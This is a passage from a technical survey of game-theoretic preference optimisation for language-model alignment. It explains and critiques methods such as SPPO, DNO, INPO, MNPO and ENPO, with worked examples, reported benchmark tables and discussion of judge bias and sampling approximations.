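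An exact step always produces a policy that beats its predecessor. The step maximises P(π ≻ πₜ) − KL(π, πₜ)/η, which equals 1/2 when π = πₜ, so

P(πₜ₊₁ ≻ πₜ) ≥ 1/2 + KL(πₜ₊₁, πₜ)/η.

Rosset and colleagues call this monotonic improvement, but a policy can beat the previous one without moving closer to the equilibrium. In the running example, one step from the uniform policy at η = 1 gives a policy that beats the uniform one 50.2% of the time but is further from the original equilibrium. Policies can also cycle forever, with each one beating the one before it.

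The equilibrium guarantee covers only the average of all the policies. With the usual three rounds, the guarantee's bound on the duality gap exceeds the largest possible gap unless every policy stays within a KL divergence of about 0.19 from the starting policy.

### SPO: the share of samples beaten as a reward

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) introduced Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). It rewards each response with the share of the policy's other samples that the response beats in the judge's comparisons. With five samples, a response that beats three of the other four gets 0.75. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then raises the expected reward. This reward estimates rₜ(y), so SPO doesn't need to train a reward model. Because the reward compares a response with samples from the current policy, a response that scored well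 in one round can score badly in the next.

With exact updates on single responses, SPO is the multiplicative-weights algorithm, and the average of its policies approaches the original equilibrium. The practical version replaces the exact step with an algorithm such as PPO. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) report in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* that SPO was tested on robotic and game tasks, not language models. SPO was also designed for such tasks, because the judge compares whole trajectories and its preferences need not break down into scores for single moves. Rosset and colleagues thought SPO was hard to apply to language models because it has to update the policy, the reward and a variance-reducing baseline together.

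*REBEL* (2024) replaces the reinforcement-learning step in SPO with least squares. It takes two responses y and y′, draws an opponent y″ from πₜ, and fits h(y, y′)/η to the difference between their results against y″. Here h is the log-ratio gap with πₜ as the reference, so log Zₜ cancels. The target is 1 if y beats y″ and y′ loses to it, and 0 if both win or both lose. Averaged over opponents, the target is rₜ(y) − rₜ(y′), as the multiplicative-weights step requires. The regret bound in *REBEL* also allows for an imperfect regression, unlike the basic analysis of the exact step.

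### SPPO: a target for each response

Wu, Sun and colleagues gave their method the same full name as SPO and abbreviate it SPPO. They keep the equation for single responses and replace log Zₜ with η/2. The loss is the average over sampled responses of

[log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) − η(r̂(y) − 1/2)]²,

where r̂(y) is the estimated win rate.

Suppose a response wins four of five comparisons with samples from πₜ. Its estimated win rate is 0.8, so the target for its log-ratio is 0.3η. At η = 1, the loss is zero when the new policy gives the response e^0.3, or about 1.35, times its old probability. A response that wins one of five has a target of −0.3, which corresponds to about 0.74 times its old probability, and the probability of one that wins half the time should not change. In the paper, the K samples include the response itself, which scores 1/2 against itself. With K = 5, a response that is certain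 to beat the other four therefore has an estimated win rate of 0.9.

The constant η/2 approximates log Zₜ well when η is small. In the running example with a uniform policy, log Zₜ exceeds η/2 by only 0.001 at η = 1.

But Wu, Sun and colleagues trained with η = 1,000. At that value, the true log Zₜ in the example exceeds η/2 by about 66. The exact step would raise A's probability from 1/3 to almost 1, a log-ratio of 1.1, whereas SPPO's target log-ratio for A is 67. For the response with four wins out of five, the target is 300, which would multiply its probability by about 10¹³⁰. No training run gets near such a target. While the log-ratio is far below it, the gradient is almost proportional to r̂(y) − 1/2, and the learning rate and number of gradient steps determine how far the policy moves. SPPO then behaves like a policy-gradient method with the win rate as reward, a connection that Wu,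 Sun and colleagues also draw. Their convergence theorem doesn't cover these runs because it uses the exact normaliser and a step size of order 1/√T.

### Why a target for each response can raise the winner's probability

Pairwise losses such as DPO's and IPO's can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely. SPPO instead sets a level for each log-ratio. Let a and b be the log-ratios of the winner and the loser divided by η. With a single pair and a certain winner, the SPPO loss is

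(a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)² = ½(a − b − 1)² + ½(a + b)².

The first term on the right is a squared pairwise loss like IPO's. The second penalises any movement of the two log-ratios in the same direction. If a = −1 and b = −2, the gap a − b is 1 and the pairwise term is zero, but the SPPO loss is 4.5. The loss is zero only when the winner has gained probability and the loser has lost it.

This describes the minimum of the loss, which a training run may not reach. Because responses share parameters, lowering the losing response's probability can also lower the winning one's, and a run that stops early may never correct this. SPPO does at least provide a gradient against this joint decline, which the pairwise loss does not.

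### What SPPO achieved

Wu, Sun and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 for three rounds, each on a third of the roughly 60,000 prompts in UltraFeedback. For each prompt, they sampled five responses and trained on the best and worst as judged by PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter network. Because PairRM compares responses in pairs, its preferences can be cyclic. They evaluated the model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4-Turbo as both judge and opponent.

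| Model | Length-controlled | Uncorrected | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.1% | 14.7% | 1,676 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 22.3% | 23.4% | 2,189 |
| Iterative IPO, round 3 | 20.1% | 22.5% | 2,760 |
| Iterative DPO by Snorkel | 26.4% | 30.2% | 2,736 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.5% | 31.0% | 2,163 |

The Snorkel model, which the company Snorkel trained from the same starting model with the same judge, is the stronger baseline. Against it, SPPO's lead in length-controlled win rate falls from about six points to two. On Arena-Hard, SPPO scored 23.3 and the Snorkel model 20.7. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the starting model, three rounds of SPPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 22.9% to 38.8%.

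PairRM defines the game in these experiments, and iterative IPO beat SPPO under PairRM in the third round. Wu, Sun and colleagues attribute this to IPO exploiting PairRM's bias towards long answers. Their explanation is a good reason to prefer the SPPO model, but it identifies a flaw in PairRM and gives no evidence that SPPO came closer to the equilibrium of PairRM's game.

Estimating the win rate from all five responses instead of only the two selected ones made little difference to the final length-controlled score (28.5% against 28.3%), but raised the uncorrected score from 28.2% to 31.0%.

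These results date from 2024, and later comparisons have been less favourable. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, compared SPPO with DPO on the newer Gemma-2-9B-it. SPPO scored 1.6 points higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 but 1.7 points lower on Arena-Hard, where it also scored below the starting model. Tsai and colleagues also found that SPPO scored below the starting model, but they tuned only the learning rate and draw no conclusion about the method.

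### DNO: soft labels in theory

Rosset and colleagues cancel log Zₜ by working with pairs. In the theoretical version of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), the label for a pair is σ(rₜ(y) − rₜ(y′)), the model's prediction is σ(h(y, y′)/η), and the logistic loss measures the mismatch. For every pair, the loss is smallest when

h(y, y′) = η[rₜ(y) − rₜ(y′)],

which is the multiplicative-weights step.

Ordinary online DPO misses the regularised equilibrium because its labels are preference probabilities, which a difference of log-ratios can't always reproduce. DNO keeps the logistic loss but derives its labels from differences in win rate, which a single policy can match for every pair, even when the preferences form a cycle. The correct policy minimises the loss on each pair, so the pairs can also come from another model, such as a stronger teacher. Rosset and colleagues bound the squared distance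 between the fitted policy and the one an exact step would produce. The bound shrinks as the number of pairs grows, but it is loose if the training pairs rarely resemble the responses of those two policies.

### DNO in practice: DPO on selected pairs

Estimating all the win rates accurately would take many judgements, so the practical version replaces each soft label with 1 and keeps only pairs with a clear winner. The loss then becomes the DPO loss, with πₜ as the reference policy.

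The justification needs a rescaling because win rates lie between 0 and 1, so a soft label can't exceed σ(1), about 0.73. Rosset and colleagues point out that multiplying both the win-rate difference and h/η by a constant c doesn't move the minimum. With c = 10, a difference of 0.5 gives a soft label of nearly 1 (σ(5) ≈ 0.993).

With the soft label of 0.993, the loss is minimised at h = 0.5η, whereas a label of exactly 1 has no finite optimum unless another pair pushes h in the opposite direction. Training then has to stop for another reason, such as reaching the end of the pass. The hard label is also the same for a difference of 0.5 as for a difference of 0.9.

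The judging also changes. GPT-4-Turbo scores six responses together, giving each up to 6 points. Five come from the policy and one is a "gold" response from GPT-4-Turbo. The winner of a pair needs at least 5 points and a lead of two over the loser, or of one if the winner came from the policy being trained. Because the scores put the responses to a prompt in order, the pairs drawn from them can't form a cycle like the one between A, B and C in the running example, which excludes the kind of preference the game was introduced to handle.

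### What survives of the equilibrium claim

Part of the claim holds for a simpler procedure. Suppose a developer draws both responses from πₜ, labels them with random judgements, uses every pair and minimises the DPO loss with πₜ as the reference. The policy stays the same after a round only if all the log-ratio gaps are zero at the minimum. The stationarity condition for DPO then requires every response to win half the time against πₜ. If πₜ can produce every response, it is an original equilibrium. Resetting the reference each round therefore removes the mismatch that a fixed reference creates for online DPO.

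An algorithm can have the equilibrium as a fixed point and still not converge to it. When win rates are close to one half, each round of training with the DPO loss is a multiplicative-weights step with η = 4/τ, where τ is the coefficient in the loss. At the common setting of τ = 0.1, the step size is 40, and plain multiplicative-weights steps of any size drift away from a mixed equilibrium.

The practical algorithm adds a margin filter, a teacher's responses and some pairs from earlier rounds, at most 30% of those from the previous round and 15% of those from the round before that. With hard labels, the choice of pairs affects the result, so each of these additions can change the point at which training stops. Rosset and colleagues say only that a carefully designed iterative DPO could approach the equilibrium. Tsai and colleagues state that the practical version doesn't inherit the guarantees.

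### DNO's results and a later replication

Rosset and colleagues started from Orca-2.5, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B. GPT-4-Turbo supplied the gold responses, scored the candidates, and served as judge and opponent on AlpacaEval 2.0. SPIN, one of the comparison methods, always treats the teacher's response as the winner.

| Training | Length-controlled | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.8% | 7.0% |
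| Offline DPO, four passes | 19.5% | 18.2% |
| SPIN, three rounds | 16.2% | 16.1% |
| DNO with only teacher-won pairs, three rounds | 21.6% | 19.2% |
| DNO, three rounds | 22.6% | 25.0% |
| Pairs from all DNO rounds, one shuffled pass | 18.6% | 18.3% |
| DNO, ten times more prompts, six rounds | 33.1% | 34.4% |

The abstract reports a gain of 26 points, from 7% to 33%, but that compares an uncorrected score with a length-controlled one. Comparing scores of the same type gives gains of 22 and 27 points. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10, the larger run raised the average only from 6.88 to 6.97.

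The shuffled pass trained the starting model on all the pairs generated in the three rounds at once, and it lost four points on the length-controlled measure. The order of training therefore seems to matter as well as the data.

Tsai and colleagues published an independent replication in 2026 from experiments they ran in 2024. They replaced GPT-4-Turbo with GPT-4o in all of its roles. Three rounds raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 31.7% to 45.3%, and that of Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 from 6.8% to 18.4%. With Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the annotator instead of GPT-4o, the gain for the 8B Llama model was 62% as large.

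In the ablations, varying the minimum margin from one to five points changed the length-controlled score by at most 2.4 points, so the filter meant to justify the DPO loss had little visible effect in that range. Removing the gold responses lowered the score from 43.9% to 37.0%, more than half of that run's gain over the starting model. This suggests that much of the improvement comes from learning from a teacher rather than from self-play. However, the uncorrected win rate fell by only 0.9 points, and the full procedure's answers were twice as long, so the size of the effect depends on how well the length correction works for very long answers. All the results come from single runs, and a judge tends to favour models trained on its own outputs. The replication supports DNO as a training recipe, but it did not measure the duality gap or the average policy.

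### INPO: win rates from single judgements

Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) applies the same subtraction to the penalised game. The penalised update starts from a mixture of πₜ and the fixed reference μ, so the log-ratio gap has two anchors:

hₜ(y, y′) = log(π(y)/π(y′)) − (1 − ητ) log(πₜ(y)/πₜ(y′)) − ητ log(μ(y)/μ(y′)).

The exact update sets this gap to η[rₜ(y) − rₜ(y′)]. INPO doesn't estimate those win rates. It draws both responses from πₜ, has the judge pick one, and minimises

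(hₜ(y⁺, y⁻) − η/2)².

As with IPO, the squared loss averages the labels over many pairs and recovers the differences in win rate, so one judgement per pair is enough. By contrast, SPPO with five samples compares ten pairs per prompt.

The INPO paper writes the target as 1/(2η) because its η is the inverse of the step size. Wu, Huang and colleagues list the target as 1/(2τ) in a comparison of methods, which is correct only when the step size is 1/τ. At that step size, πₜ drops out of the gap and the loss is ordinary IPO with μ as the reference.

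INPO's update is the penalised plain step, whose last policy converges to the regularised equilibrium if the step size is small enough. Its loss is therefore more closely linked than those of the other methods here to a guarantee about the policy a developer would deploy, but this link depends on two conditions that are easy to break.

The first is that the two responses are independent draws from πₜ, which, as with IPO, rules out pairing the best of several samples with the worst. The second is that the labels are random, with y winning with probability P(y ≻ y′). A developer who always records the more probable winner trains on a different game. In the running example, A would always beat B, B would always beat C and C would always beat A, and the equilibrium would change from (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

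Tsai and colleagues report that INPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, starting from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and using an open preference model as the judge during training. Unlike DNO, it used no teacher responses or proprietary annotator. The two scores don't show which algorithm is better, because the starting models and training judges differ. INPO has since served mainly as a baseline for newer methods such as COMAL.

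### MNPO: several past policies at once

Training against the latest policy alone can make a model swing from one style to another. Wu, Huang and colleagues respond with Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization (MNPO), in which a policy faces n − 1 opponents. In the theoretical update, the new policy starts from the geometric mean of the opponents and gains probability where its average win rate against them is high:

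πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ [product of πⱼ(y)]^(1/(n−1)) exp(η × average of P(y ≻ πⱼ)).

The multiplayer game has the same symmetric equilibria as the two-player game. Each player's payoff is its average win rate against the others. When the others all use the same policy, this average equals the win rate against that policy, which is the payoff in the two-player game.

The practical version, TD-MNPO, takes the opponents from recent rounds. Its loss compares the log-ratio gap, measured relative to a weighted mixture of past policies, with either a fixed target or a difference in reward. INPO is the special case that uses πₜ and μ as the two anchors.

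Wu, Huang and colleagues present the fixed target as equivalent to estimating win rates against all the opponents. That holds only if every opponent equals the policy that supplies the responses. Both responses come from the current policy and are compared only with each other, so their labels contain information only about win rates against that policy. The older policies slow the change in the current policy but do not serve as opponents.

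This may improve stability. Suppose that each step of plain self-play starts from an equal geometric mixture of the last two policies but still uses win rates against the latest. Near the original equilibrium of the running example, at η = 1, the deviation still grows, but by about 7% per circuit instead of 37%. If the win rates are also measured against the average of the last two policies, as the theoretical update prescribes, the deviation grows by about 32% per circuit, because half of the win-rate information is out of date.

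Wu, Huang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-it for three rounds, with the reward model ArmoRM supplying the preferences and GPT-5-mini judging the benchmarks.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2 | 45.0 | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.4 | 45.6 | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 56.0 | 43.9 | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.1 | 48.0 | 6.95 |
| TD-MNPO | 57.3 | 52.3 | 7.03 |

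TD-MNPO's lead over INPO is clearest on Arena-Hard, at 4.2 points. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so even this lead is not decisive. The paper also highlights that TD-MNPO scored above zero on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest while every baseline scored zero, but its 3.3% is one problem out of thirty.

ArmoRM scores each response separately, so the preferences in this experiment can't be cyclic. Any benefit from the older policies therefore didn't come from handling cycles better.

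Another version of MNPO trains several policies at once, each with its own reward model and with the other policies as anchors. The policies then have different objectives, and their payoffs no longer sum to a constant. Wu, Huang and colleagues claim no convergence guarantee for this version. With three reward models, the policies scored 56.0 to 59.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 50.3 to 51.2 on Arena-Hard. All three beat INPO on Arena-Hard but scored below the version with a single reward model, which reached 52.3.

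## Approximations in sampling, judging and optimisation

The equations of the preference game assume exact preference probabilities, responses drawn from the stated policies, and fully minimised losses. Training runs replace each of these with an approximation that takes fewer resources. Some approximations only add noise or slow training, but others change the game, so even perfect convergence would lead to a different policy.

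### Where the preference probabilities come from

Online training needs fresh judgements on many thousands of pairs, so developers usually rely on a model's estimates instead of asking people. Munos and colleagues describe building a pairwise preference model by prompting a language model to choose the better of two responses, then training it on human comparisons with a cross-entropy loss. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when the estimate for each pair equals the share of people who prefer the first response, regardless of which policies generated the responses. The developer can therefore keep the model from round to round and add new comparisons. With finite data, its estimates are still least reliable for responses unlike those it was trained on.

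A scalar reward model is simpler, but it removes cycles before training starts, because the response with the highest reward beats all the others. A Bradley–Terry reward fitted to the running example under uniform sampling ranks A first. With this reward model as the judge, every Nash method that converges on the original game will therefore produce a policy that always answers A, although C beats A in 60% of real judgements.

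Experiments on Nash methods often use judges that score each response separately. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) took its training feedback from one such judge, Skywork-Reward-V2. Averaging the preference probabilities of two such reward models cannot produce a majority cycle either. If a and b are the two models' reward differences for a pair of responses, the average of σ(a) and σ(b) exceeds 1/2 exactly when a + b is positive, so the sum of the two rewards ranks all the responses. COMAL's judge therefore could not produce a cycle if it averaged the probabilities of its two reward models. With equal weights, a cycle requires at least three reward models, for the same reason that it requires three consistent judges.

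### Order bias

A model that reads two responses in sequence may favour one position. Let q(y, y′) be its estimated probability that y is better than y′ when y comes first. Suppose 80% of judges prefer A to B, and the model adds 1 to the logit of whichever response comes first. Then q(A, B) = 0.92 and q(B, A) = 0.40, which add up to 1.32 instead of 1. The model would also give a response a 73% chance of beating an identical copy shown second.

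A judge that favours the first response it reads breaks the symmetry that lets one policy play both sides of the game. If the trained policy's response always comes first, its measured win rate is too high from the start, which can be mistaken for progress. Judging two identical responses, or the same pair in both orders, reveals the bias and takes little compute.

Averaging the two orders, as online IPO in effect does, restores the symmetry whatever the bias was:

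p̂(y ≻ y′) = ½[q(y, y′) + 1 − q(y′, y)].

The averaged probabilities can still be wrong. In the example, p̂ is 0.76 instead of 0.80 because the bias raises a high probability by less than it lowers it. Averaging the two logits gives exactly 0.80 here, but only because the bias is constant on the logit scale. Neither average removes a preference for long answers, because that preference favours the same response in both orders.

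Judging each pair in both orders takes two calls. Choosing the order at random takes only one and gives the same result on average, but with more noise.

### Soft and binary labels

Using a preference model's probability as the label, as online IPO does, removes the noise of drawing a winner. At τ = 0.1, a binary label sets the target for a pair's log-ratio gap to +5 or −5. If 60% of judges prefer the first response, the average target is only 1, with a standard deviation of 4.9. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 would take about 96 labels for the same pair. A soft label of 0.6 gives the target of 1 directly, and the remaining noise comes from which responses the policy samples.

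However, soft labels pass on the model's calibration errors. If the model estimates 0.7 where the true share is 0.6, the target doubles, and more training data labelled by the same model won't correct it. Human labels are noisier, but their errors average out. A language-model judge that always returns its most likely verdict has neither advantage, because it reports only the majority winner. This changes the game being solved, as it does for INPO.

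### Uncertain preferences and risk

The risk measures that Horwitz and colleagues use in place of the win rate act on Z = P(y ≻ y″), where y″ is a response drawn from the opponent. Two of them, written so that higher is better, are

- entropic risk, −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λZ)], which is close to the win rate when λ is small and approaches the worst match-up as λ grows;
- conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of Z over a chosen fraction of the worst match-ups.

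Against a uniform opponent, the running example gives these values.

| Response | Win rate | Entropic risk, λ = 10 | CVaR, worst third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.567 | 0.477 | 0.400 |
| B | 0.467 | 0.304 | 0.200 |
| C | 0.467 | 0.393 | 0.300 |

B and C have the same win rate, but B loses to A by a wider margin than C loses to any opponent, so a risk-averse player prefers C.

The two players' payoffs no longer add up to a constant, because these risk measures aren't linear. Horwitz and colleagues show that self-play with one policy still works. The second player tries to keep P(y″ ≻ y) low, and −P(y″ ≻ y) equals P(y ≻ y″) − 1. Subtracting 1 from every outcome lowers either measure by 1, so both players have the same best reply to any given opponent. This argument holds only if the preference probabilities for the two orders of a pair add up to 1, which is another reason to correct order bias.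 Their proof of linear convergence also requires a KL penalty that is strong relative to how much the risk measure distorts the payoffs.

A risk measure over opponents can't account for disagreement among judges, because P already averages over the judges. The general version of the framework therefore estimates preferences separately for each group of judges and applies a second risk measure across the groups. This requires data on who made each judgement.

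Estimating risk from few samples introduces a bias that is absent when estimating the ordinary win rate. With a single opponent response, the entropic formula reduces to Z, so the risk aversion disappears. For B in the table, the expected estimate is 0.467 with one opponent response and 0.398 with two, while the true value is 0.304. Longer training doesn't remove this bias. Horwitz and colleagues estimate the bias from the variance within each batch and subtract a running average of these estimates. In a simulated game with 15 samples per batch, this lowered the final squared error from about 10⁻⁴ to about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

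They also trained language models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. A response won only if a language-model judge preferred it and a cost model rated it safer. The scores below are average win rates on the worst 12.5% of 100 prompts.

| Training | Random prompts | Safety and helpfulness conflict | Severe harm | Mild harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, ordinary win rate | 27.1% | 33.8% | 57.2% | 50.8% |
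| IPO, entropic risk at level 5 | 30.8% | 37.1% | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| IPO, entropic risk at level 10 | 37.1% | 40.3% | 60.9% | 53.6% |

The stronger setting improved all four scores, but each score rests on about a dozen prompts, and the weaker setting lowered two of the scores. The test also measured results on the worst prompts, whereas training emphasised the worst opponents for a given prompt. The ordinary baseline used one opponent response per estimate. The risk-averse runs must have used more for the risk measure to have any effect, so some of their gain may come from less noisy estimates.

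### Sampling from a mixture one token at a time

Nash-MD-PG and IPO-MD form the geometric mixture of the current policy π and the reference policy μ token by token instead of over whole responses, normalising after every token. Suppose β = 1/2 and responses have two tokens. Both policies choose a or b first with equal probability, and after a, both choose c or d with equal probability. After b, π chooses c 90% of the time and μ chooses d 90% of the time. Mixing over whole responses lowers the probability of b to 37.5%, whereas mixing token by token leaves it at 50%.

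| Response | π | μ | True mixture | Token-by-token mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a c | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| a d | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| b c | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| b d | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |

The true mixture starts with b only 37.5% of the time, because the two policies assign different probabilities to what follows. Token-by-token sampling chooses the first token without accounting for that difference. At β = 0.125 the error is smaller, and the true mixture starts with b 45% of the time.

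The errors multiply over a long response. The normalising constant at each token is 1 where the policies agree and less than 1 where they don't. The true mixture's probability for a response is proportional to its token-by-token probability times the product of these constants, and a hundred constants of 0.99 give a product of 0.37. The sampler computes the constants anyway, so a developer can record their product to see how far the sampled opponent is from the intended one. In 2024 the TRL library added a Nash-MD trainer that mixes token by token, alongside its existing DPO, IPO and hinge losses.

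### Temperature, truncation and old responses

Zhou and colleagues approximate the uniform pairs that EGPO needs by sampling at a high temperature. A temperature of 2, for example, takes the square root of each token's probability and renormalises. If ten sensible tokens share 99% of the probability and about 50,000 others share the remaining 1%, a temperature of 2 raises the others' share to about 88%, and the response soon turns into nonsense. Top-k sampling prevents this by allowing only the k most likely tokens at each step, but it also excludes every response that needs a token outside the top k.

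Errors in the choice of pairs don't move the fixed point of the generalised IPO loss, as long as the pairs still connect all the responses and the policy can fit every target, but an error in the opponent does. Nan and colleagues generated training responses at temperature 0.7, using only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. When both responses in a pair come from such a sampler, the opponent is a sharpened version of the policy. For single-token responses, a uniform reference and no truncation, that sharpened version is, at the fixed point, the regularised equilibrium at 0.7τ. Filtering the pairs has separate effects. INPO's derivation requires independent draws from the policy, but their INPO baseline kept only the 70% of pairs with the largest reward margins.

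Old responses remain useful as long as a judge compares them again with fresh responses from the current policy. Their old judgements measure win rates against a past opponent, so a developer who reuses those judgements in the running example keeps treating B and C as equals, as offline IPO does.

### Unfinished minimisation and averaged weights

Zhou and colleagues point out that errors accumulate from round to round when a few gradient steps replace an exact minimisation. Under the IPO loss with pairs from the current policy, how fast a response moves towards its target depends on its probability. Stopping early therefore differs from choosing a smaller step size, which would move every response the same fraction of the way. With a learning rate of 0.2, ten gradient steps remove about 99% of the error for a response with probability 0.5 and about 8% for one with probability 0.01. The policy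 then gets the balance among common responses right while rare but better ones hardly move. This can happen even when the training loss has levelled off, because rare responses contribute little to it.

Averaging parameters, as Nash-EMA does, approximates a mixture of past policies only when those policies are close together. For example, if one policy gives the first of two responses log-odds of 0 and another gives it log-odds of 4, an equal mixture of the policies produces that response 74% of the time, while averaging the log-odds produces it 88% of the time. With log-odds of 0 and 0.4, the figures are 54.9% and 55.0%.

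Munos and colleagues included Nash-EMA in their summarisation experiment. With a decay rate of 0.9995, the averaged model beat the final one 65.9% of the time. With a rate of 0.999, which discounts old parameters faster, it won 48.0% of the time. Averaging can evidently improve a model, but these win rates don't show that the averaged model approximates the mixture whose convergence the theory guarantees. Nash-MD-PG with β = 0.125 beat both averaged models, 60.0% and 55.3% of the time.

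### Responses that never appear

Judges can only compare responses that some policy has produced. Suppose a response beats the alternative 90% of the time but has odds of e^(−25) under the reference policy. At τ = 0.01, the regularised game multiplies those odds by e^40, so the equilibrium policy gives this response almost every time. But self-play starting from the reference policy would need about 70 billion samples to produce it once.

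Nan and colleagues prove that INPO has this weakness. With n pairs per round, there is a game in which INPO's duality gap stays above a constant for all T rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ e^(1/(4τ)).

At τ = 0.01 and δ = 1/2, the result covers any run with fewer than about 9 billion pairs. At τ = 0.1 the right-hand side is only about 6, so the result is uninformative for runs with a strong penalty. It is also a worst case, because a neural network that learns from similar responses may make the good response more likely before ever producing it.

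Their remedy, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), adds a second policy, the explorer, to produce informative responses. Each round has three steps.

1. ENPO samples pairs with one response from an earlier policy and one from the explorer, and adds them to a growing dataset. A judge then compares every response in the dataset with fresh responses from the current policy, which keeps the win rates up to date.
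2. The new policy minimises a squared loss whose exact solution is the penalised self-play step. An extra term rewards it for giving high probability to the current policy's own responses, which keeps the step small.
3. The next explorer is the policy on whose responses the new policy could still be most wrong. To find it, ENPO searches for an alternative policy that agrees with the new one on the pairs collected so far but disagrees strongly on the explorer's responses.

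With high probability, the regret grows roughly as √T, without a factor exponential in 1/τ. The proof assumes a finite set of policies that contains the reference policy, the equilibrium and almost every self-play step between them. It also assumes that the log-ratios between policies are bounded and that the preferences for a pair of responses in its two orders add up to 1. The number of judgements in each round grows with the cube of the round number, to about a million in round 100. Nobody can do the search in step 3 exactly for a language model.

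The practical version, DENPO, trains the explorer with a DPO loss. The "winner" of each pair is the response whose probability rose more in the latest update. The objective behind this loss has the solution

explorer(y) ∝ πₜ₋₁(y) · (πₜ(y)/πₜ₋₁(y))^(1/b),

where b is the strength of the explorer's own KL penalty. At b = 1 the explorer is simply the new policy, and at b = 1/2 it repeats the latest change once more. It no longer looks for gaps in the data. A response that both recent policies almost never give remains almost as rare under the explorer, so the guarantee for ENPO doesn't carry over.

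Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts and repeated each configuration three times. The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled and use GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

| Method | Step size relative to default | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 28.6 | 36.4 |
| INPO | 1 | 45.8 ± 0.5 | 50.8 ± 1.9 |
| INPO | 8 | 26.8 ± 1.6 | 17.7 ± 5.4 |
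| DENPO | 1 | 44.3 ± 0.8 | 50.7 ± 2.1 |
| DENPO | 8 | 47.9 ± 1.5 | 55.1 ± 2.2 |

DENPO has no advantage over INPO at the default step size, but it does better at large step sizes, where INPO performs worse than the starting model. This suggests that the extra term in step 2 stabilises training, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that term from that of the explorer. The runs with the largest step size also used a KL penalty a quarter as strong.

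The paper describes the comparison as matched in compute, but whether it is depends on the measure. After two rounds and 320,000 generated responses, DENPO at the largest step size exceeded INPO's best result after three rounds and 480,000 responses. But a DENPO round took 15.9 GPU-hours and an INPO round 7.2, so the two DENPO rounds took about 50% more GPU time than the three INPO rounds.

### What a fixed dataset must contain

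With offline data, the learner can't collect missing comparisons, so the dataset must already cover the right ones. To learn the best policy against a fixed reward, covering that policy's responses is enough. For a game, *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) requires *unilateral coverage*, meaning that the data must cover comparisons between the equilibrium policy's responses and those of any other policy. Otherwise, a response that judges never compared with the equilibrium policy's responses might beat them. If one of 1,000 responses is a Condorcet winner and the KL penalty is weak, the comparisons that matter are mostly the 999 that include the winner, out of 499,500 possible pairs.

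Earlier methods handled limited data through pessimism, lowering the estimated payoff of poorly covered responses. Their bound on the duality gap shrinks as 1/√n for n comparisons. Zhang and colleagues instead fit the payoffs by least squares without pessimism, solve the penalised game as if the fit were exact, and prove a bound that shrinks as 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. Reducing the bound tenfold then takes about ten times as much data instead of a hundred times.

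The KL penalty limits the payoff lost to errors in the estimated win rates. If the estimates are off by at most ε, the logits of a best reply computed from them are off by at most ε/τ, where τ is the weight of the penalty, and using that reply loses at most ε²/(2τ) in payoff. This bound is proportional to the squared error, which falls as 1/n with n samples. At ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.002 for τ = 0.1 but 0.2 for τ = 0.001, so the benefit disappears as τ approaches zero and the game becomes unpenalised.

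The theorem assumes that a finite set of candidate payoff functions contains the true one. The bound grows with a coverage constant, which measures how far two candidates that agree on the data can differ on a comparison needed to solve the game. If every pair of responses has its own parameter, this constant is at least as large as the inverse probability of the rarest response in the data, which is extremely large for text. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the preference model generalises well from the responses in the data to other responses.

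## Comparing the objectives and checking a trained policy

Few experiments change the objective while keeping the model, prompts and judge the same. Two that come close are a 2024 summarisation study and a 2025 study on safety prompts. Both rank language models by win rate, which does not measure how far each model is from equilibrium.

### Six online methods on summarisation

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* compared six methods for training a 770-million-parameter T5X model that could already summarise. Five trained on fresh responses compared by a 3-billion-parameter preference model. The sixth, labelled RL, maximised the score of a separate reward model under a KL penalty. Each method had three runs with different random seeds. PaLM 2, a language model that did not supply the training signal, then judged summaries of 2,000 texts for each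 pair of runs. Each table entry is the row method's win rate against the column method, in percent, averaged over nine such comparisons.

| | IPO | IPO-MD | DPO | Nash-MD-PG | SLiC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IPO** | 50 | 51.5 | 60.8 | 62.1 | 60.8 | 79.1 |
| **IPO-MD** | 48.5 | 50 | 60.0 | 60.8 | 59.4 | 77.8 |
| **DPO** | 39.2 | 40.0 | 50 | 52.0 | 49.3 | 72.7 |
| **Nash-MD-PG** | 37.9 | 39.2 | 48.0 | 50 | 47.9 | 72.9 |
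| **SLiC** | 39.2 | 40.6 | 50.7 | 52.1 | 50 | 72.8 |
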